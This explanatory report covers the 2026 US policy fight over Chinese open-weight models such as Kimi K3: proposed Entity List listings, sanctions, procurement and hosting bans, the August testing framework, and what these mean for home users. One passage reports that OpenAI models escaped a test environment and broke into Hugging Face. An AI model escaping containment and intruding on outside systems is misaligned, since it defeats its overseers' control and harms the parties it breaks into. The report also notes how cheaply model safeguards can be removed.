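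However, the plan presents these as needs of companies, governments and universities, and says little about individuals who want control over their own software. It treats cost mainly as an obstacle to renting large amounts of computing power, whereas one forum member had worked out that not renting was far cheaper.

The bigger difference between r/LocalLLaMA members and the White House is over where a model comes from. Running a model locally offers much the same privacy, control and savings whether the weights come from Meta or DeepSeek, so a home user who wants these benefits has no reason to prefer an American model. The White House wants the leading open models to be American, so it has reason to see an excellent free model from a Chinese company as a setback, even if it is the best one a member can run.

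## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, second on the Vals index and first on a leaderboard for web design code. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. The announcement came a year after the AI Action Plan had called for leading open models from America.

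### Eleven days in July

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials were again considering limits on Chinese models, after dropping four earlier attempts. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. It had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains. The National Security Agency (NSA) and a White House cyber office had considered issuing a public warning. The White House had considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

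Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four, and some of those officials have since left the government. Axios's account of this history relies entirely on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce answered its questions. The month before, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had also held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, in that case to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the listings.

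On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

Officials said Moonshot had copied from Fable 5, a closed model made by Anthropic. Moonshot denied it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed anything. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance. Their views don't prove that Moonshot copied nothing, but they make it doubtful that stopping distillation would have kept Moonshot from building K3.

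American companies objected to a ban before anyone had formally proposed one. Also on 22 July, the new Little Tech Association sent letters from nearly 200 startups to President Trump, Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary, asking for targeted safeguards instead. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) names the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signers. The signers, who have an obvious stake in the outcome, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups.

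Two days later Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and other large firms published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The letter defended open models in general more than Chinese ones. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic did not. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, with no new federal restriction in place.

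### The August testing framework

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework, which reportedly applies to the most capable closed models and exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

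The White House had no plans to publish the text, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore know of the exemption only through the press and might not notice if officials changed it. A search found no report of a change by early December.

The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. On 12 June Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off a model worldwide once its weights were public, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones.

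The reports do not make clear how the framework treats Chinese open models. A Chinese developer could ignore a voluntary scheme, but once the weights are released, the government can test them without the developer's help. American and British government testers published a joint assessment of K3 soon after its launch.

### What each measure could reach

Members of r/LocalLLaMA had argued that enforcement becomes pointless once weights are public. That claim can be checked against each of the measures under discussion in 2026.

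| Measure | Whom it binds | Someone who already has the files |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporters of US goods, software and technology to the listed company | Could keep using them |
| Sanctions | People and firms doing business with the developer | Could probably keep using them, depending on the wording |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and companies selling to them | Could keep using them outside government work |
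| Security warning | Nobody | Could ignore it |
| Disclosure duty | US companies that use Chinese models | Could keep using them, but a company would have to say so |
| Hosting rule | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | Could run them at home, but perhaps not on rented machines |

An Entity List entry restricts what Americans send to a company, but it does not stop anyone from downloading models the company gives away. The entries that Commerce added in November 2026 require a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built models from Zhipu, also called Z.AI, into their products even though Zhipu is already on the list. This suggests that a listing does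 not cut off American access to a developer's models, although one of Axios' sources said it effectively would.

Listing a developer might still slow its next model by making chips and tools harder to get. But after being listed, Zhipu released a model in 2026 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

Sanctions could go further, because they can forbid payments and contracts in both directions. One proposal was for the president to declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. A free download involves no payment, so the effect on home users would depend on how officials defined a transaction. Large hosting companies would find sanctions harder to avoid. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign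 a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions on Moonshot could make that agreement illegal.

Congress has concentrated on government use. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would ban models associated with ten Chinese developers from the Defense Department, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

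The defence bill also covers "derivative models", whose weights come substantially from a banned model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Hobbyists routinely make such models, for example by quantizing Alibaba's Qwen to 4 bits for use with llama.cpp, though this would matter only if somebody wanted to use the result in defence work. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed different versions of the defence bill by mid-October. A search to early December found no report that either the defence bill or the FIREWALL Act had become law.

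On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a security warning accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically extracting the abilities of American models, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The warning is about how those companies built their models and gives a home user little help in deciding whether a particular download is safe to run.

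A rule against hosting Chinese models would come closest to affecting r/LocalLLaMA. Commerce has a programme for keeping risky foreign technology out of American supply chains, which it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024 and against Chinese connected-car technology in January 2025. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services. Such a rule could require Hugging Face to remove the model files. The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 might have had a similar effect, since no host can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is secure. Microsoft already tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models.

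Hosting matters more for K3 than for the models that made the forum popular. At 4 bits per weight, K3 takes up about

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1,400 gigabytes. That is 400 times as much as the 7-billion-weight LLaMA that Willison ran on a laptop, and far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who download K3 would need to rent machines to run it at a useful speed, and a government can regulate the companies that rent them out. A small Qwen model on somebody's own graphics card is beyond the reach of every measure in the table.

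The members were therefore right about files that people have copied and can run themselves, but wrong if they meant that a government can do nothing else. It can make a model harder to find, keep it out of businesses that worry about legal risk and their customers, and try to make the next model harder to build. The November 2026 rule on remote access to American chips is meant to do the last of these. Kratsios had said that Moonshot used computing clusters in Thailand, and the rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

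### The security case for limits

Republican committee chairmen in the House made the fullest official case against Chinese models on 20 November, in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China. They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than the phone equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

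Their most serious evidence concerns cyberattacks. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The developer rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer presumably competes with Zhipu, but the federal assessment of the same model is broadly consistent with its report. The chairmen estimated that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

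In 2024, NTIA had planned to use the time open models took to catch up with closed ones as a warning period. For this ability, that was about five months. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind.

However, an American open-weight model with the same skill would be as useful to a criminal, and the August framework reportedly exempts such a model from testing. Limits on American hosts would also do little to stop attackers elsewhere, because anyone can copy a model's files to a server in another country. The chairmen cite breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, but an American hosting rule might not have prevented them.

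Flaws in the models themselves are a better reason to treat Chinese ones differently. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. However, most programming does not involve those subjects, and the finding does not establish that anyone introduced the flaw deliberately.

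Federal testers also found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Users can train an American open-weight model to stop refusing too, so this difference matters less for open-weight models than it seems to.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that widespread adoption would make other countries dependent on Chinese systems and give Beijing leverage. This leverage would be greater over businesses than over hobbyists, because a business that needs the next version may have to accept new licence terms, as K3's large commercial users already must. A hobbyist can keep running a saved copy on a home computer whatever Moonshot decides.

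### The case against them

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safety filters could not distinguish its requests from an attacker's. It then used GLM 5.2, made by Zhipu, a company on the Entity List. Running the model on its own hardware, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it said would usually take days, and none of the sensitive data left its machines. This is a documented benefit to weigh against the attacks, although one incident can't show how often defenders need such a model.

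Cost is the more common reason for using Chinese models. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes a North Carolina executive who uses DeepSeek to find business leads and sees no need for the best American models when a cheap one is "good enough". It also quotes Mozilla's technology chief, who had switched to K3 within days of its launch. K3's weights were not yet public, so the technology chief was using an online service, not running the model locally. Neither person is identified as a member of r/LocalLLaMA, and a search found no news reports quoting the forum on the dispute.

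David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Forum members had expressed much the same suspicion years earlier. An unnamed source told Axios that the labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI joined the industry letter, which is evidence against the broadest version of Sacks's accusation. Anthropic said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

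Both Just Security articles reject an immediate ban, and they disagree mainly about whether a model's origin should matter. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes giving every capable model the same tests and allowing those that pass into the American market. It would leave accusations of copying to the International Trade Commission, which can already block imports that infringe intellectual property. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would use test results to justify restrictions on particular Chinese developers and uses.

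Testing Chinese and American models equally answers the cyberattack argument better, because it would also identify a dangerous American model. But if a test doesn't find a flaw until after release, officials can only order hosts to withdraw the model.

### The position in December 2026

Commerce had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou. On 20 November Reuters reported that officials had still "stopped short" of punishing Chinese AI companies (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A few days later Commerce added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Commerce cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips,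 not Alibaba's Qwen models.

The newest idea is to require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, but it was unclear whether it had much support. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service. The House chairmen had recommended steps to find out which models American organisations use, and one of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure idea.

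Beijing may restrict the supply of Chinese models before Washington does. China's commerce ministry is adding 40 products, including some in AI, to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. American substitutes include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, which came out in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and would need about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it is no easier to fit on an ordinary home computer than many competing Chinese models.

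A search up to early December found no federal rule that stops people in the United States from downloading a Chinese model's weights and running them at home.
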